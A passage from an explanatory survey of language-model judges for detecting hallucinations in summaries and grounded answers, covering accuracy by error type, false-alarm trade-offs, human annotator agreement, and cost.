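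One precaution is to tell the judge to treat the source as true. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) does this in a judge prompt for text written from structured data. The prompt includes the rule "NEVER penalize implausibility of any kind" and applies it even to a period that runs from 2000 to 1900. It also has separate labels for reversed relations and negations.

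### Tests of newer judges by type of error

The most relevant test by type is the one by Bai and colleagues, published in January 2026. They took accurate summaries of news and encyclopedia articles and had language models plant one kind of error in each. Several of the kinds closely match those discussed earlier:

- swapping a name for another from the source
- turning "might" or "predicted" into a statement of fact
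- merging two sentences so that one subject receives the actions of both
- reversing the order or causal direction of two events

People then checked the 519 texts in the test set. Each judge had to choose one of six error types or "no error". The number of texts of each type follows from the published percentages:

| Correct label | Texts | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
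| Predicate (wrong relation or lost hedge) | 85 | 63.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% | 78.8% |
| Entity (swapped name or oversimplified term) | 21 | 57.1% | 61.9% | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| Circumstance (such as time or place) | 29 | 62.1% | 58.6% | 34.5% | 58.6% |
| Coreference (swapped pronoun or merged sentences) | 64 | 42.2% | 43.8% | 37.5% | 9.4% |
| Link (reversed order or cause) | 30 | 16.7% | 0.0% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
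| Added information | 38 | 60.5% | 81.6% | 81.6% | 86.8% |
| No error | 252 | 41.3% | 80.2% | 54.0% | 81.0% |

The percentages in the table measure whether a judge chose the right label, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so they don't show that o3 never notices a reversed cause. A judge that spots a merged sentence but calls it an entity error gets no credit, although that is a reasonable description of attributing one person's actions to another. On six benchmarks that asked only for a yes or no, GPT-5 had the highest average score of all the models in the study, 85.9%, compared with 81.4% for MiniCheck.

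The "no error" row is easier to interpret. GPT-5 gave an error label to about 59% of the accurate texts, and o3 to about 20%.

The researchers' own trained models scored 91% and 92% on this test. Their scores fell to about 81% when a different language model planted the errors, which suggests that they had partly learned patterns particular to the models that wrote their training data. They still scored well above the prompted judges.

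The earlier paper *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a similar range of errors in single sentences. Each model was given a sentence and two paraphrases or translations, one of them faulty. The faults included negations and changed names, numbers, dates and pronouns. Error rates varied between these types but showed no clear pattern. The best judge for English paraphrases, Llama 3 70B, averaged an F1 of 0.86 over six prompts, slightly below the 0.90 of a small entailment model. The wording of the prompt greatly affected some models' scores. Llama 3 8B scored 0.35 when the prompt asked which version was a "hallucination" and 0.87 when it asked which one supported the source.

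For the strongest models of late 2026, the evidence by type is thin, and most of it comes from neighbouring tasks:

| Kind of error | Closest test of a recent judge | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misattached numbers | Claude Opus 5.5 checking numbers in AI-written papers | Rejected 34 of 53 unsupported numbers | The judge saw selected evidence, not all the files |
| Negations and conflicting numbers | GPT-6 Sol looking for contradictions | Caught 90% of 63 | Both statements were in the same document |
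| Swapped roles | None found | | |
| Merged people | None found | | |

The first result comes from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, and the second from Liu and colleagues. *C2-Faith* (2026) adds some evidence from step-by-step reasoning, where researchers replaced one step with a plausible but illogical version. Judges caught 81% to 100% of the changes, depending on the type of edit, even though the smallest edits mostly swapped a number or an operator. Their success depended little on how closely the new step resembled the old one, whereas an overlap check would behave very differently. However, the test did not involve a source document.

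Liu and colleagues' results also give a rough idea of how well a judge detects subtle errors. In RAGTruth, GPT-6 Sol caught 95% of the responses with an evident error and 78% of the 77 whose errors were all subtle. Both groups mix conflicts with baseless information, so these figures don't show how well it detects recombination errors. We also can't use the older failures in the ChatGPT and FaithBench results to predict how often a current judge would miss "Birch sued Alder".

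### False alarms

A judge can achieve high recall simply by being suspicious. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-6 Sol with "decision models", which choose between fixed answers and give a probability for each without writing any text. These are the results for 2,675 RAGTruth responses:

| Judge | Faulty responses missed | Sound responses flagged | Balanced accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
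| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | $10.97 |
| Perplexity's decision model | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | $0.09 |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | $0.22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2% | 70% | 64.0% | $0.44 |

The first three have almost the same balanced accuracy but make very different mistakes. This matters more when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are faulty and the rates stay the same. GPT-6 Sol would flag 47 of the 50, along with about 274 sound answers, so only 15% of its warnings would be right. Perplexity's model would flag about 34 of the 50 and 30 sound answers, so about half of its warnings would be right. A hospital might prefer GPT-6 Sol because it misses fewer faulty answers, but a newsroom with one editor might prefer Perplexity's model because there would be fewer warnings to check.

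Some of GPT-6 Sol's false alarms may be real errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed. Others may come from a mismatch between the prompt and the labels. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) studied such a mismatch in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, using seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Humans had labeled whether answers to general-knowledge questions were factually correct. When the prompt instead asked whether a short reference answer supported everything in the response, judges flagged true extra details. Asking about factual correctness reduced this bias for most combinations of judge and answering model.

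That remedy doesn't work for grounded generation, where the judge should reject a detail that is true but unsupported. The prompt's rules for borderline cases, such as common knowledge and reasonable inferences, still have to match those used by the people who labelled the data.

### How well human annotators agree

The accuracy of a judge is really its agreement with human labels, so it can't mean much if people disagree with one another. For two annotators, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement as Fleiss' kappa does:

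κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of texts on which they agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two annotators agree on 90% of texts and each marks 10% as faulty, then p_e = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ is only 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for more annotators.

| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gogoulou and colleagues | Single-sentence paraphrases | 0.90 (English), 0.88 (Swedish) |
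| Valjakka and colleagues | Answers to questions | 0.81 |
| Bao and colleagues | Summaries, clear cases only | 0.75 |
| Bao and colleagues | Summaries, with a "questionable" category | 0.58 |
| FRANK | Sentences in news summaries | 0.53 |

People agree well about single sentences and less well about summaries. The agreement figures for FaithBench were calculated after the annotators had discussed their differences. When they worked independently, agreement was sometimes as low as zero. Good agreement within one team also doesn't guarantee that another team would agree. Tang and colleagues list a kappa of 0.80 for the dataset by Maynez and colleagues, yet its labels sometimes conflict with FRANK's for the same summaries.

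Wrong labels limit the score that even a perfect judge can get. If 10% of the texts labelled "supported" are really unsupported, and 10% of those labelled "unsupported" are really supported, a judge that is always right will have a balanced accuracy of 90%. Current judges still fall short of human agreement in some settings, though. Valjakka and colleagues found that none of their automatic methods agreed with a human annotator as closely as a second human did.

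### Cost

A single verdict from a language model is now cheap. GPT-6 Sol cost about 0.4 cents per RAGTruth response and took two seconds. More detailed output costs more. GPT-5 cost about 4.6 cents per text in the study by Bai and colleagues, where judges had to explain and correct each error.

Checking each claim in a separate call multiplies the cost because the judge rereads the source every time. At GPT-6 Sol's price of $2 per million input tokens, reading a 5,000-token source once costs one cent, so checking 20 claims one at a time costs about 20 cents, before any discount for repeated text. Showing the judge only the relevant passages would avoid much of this extra cost.

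Another way to save money is to let a cheap judge decide most cases and pass the uncertain ones to a second judge. Liu and colleagues used Perplexity's model as the first judge and sent the 20% of RAGTruth responses it was least confident about to Jev. Balanced accuracy rose to 84.6%, slightly above GPT-6 Sol's, at little more than 1% of GPT-6 Sol's cost. They chose the 20% share using the test data, but balanced accuracy was still 84.2% when they used separate data to choose it.

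The cheap judge may be less suitable for text written by stronger models. On the RAGTruth responses by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which contain the fewest errors, Perplexity's model had a balanced accuracy of 54%, compared with 80% for GPT-6 Sol. Passing on uncertain cases also works only if a judge reports lower confidence when it is wrong. Across all the tasks in the study, GPT-6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in 69% of its wrong verdicts.
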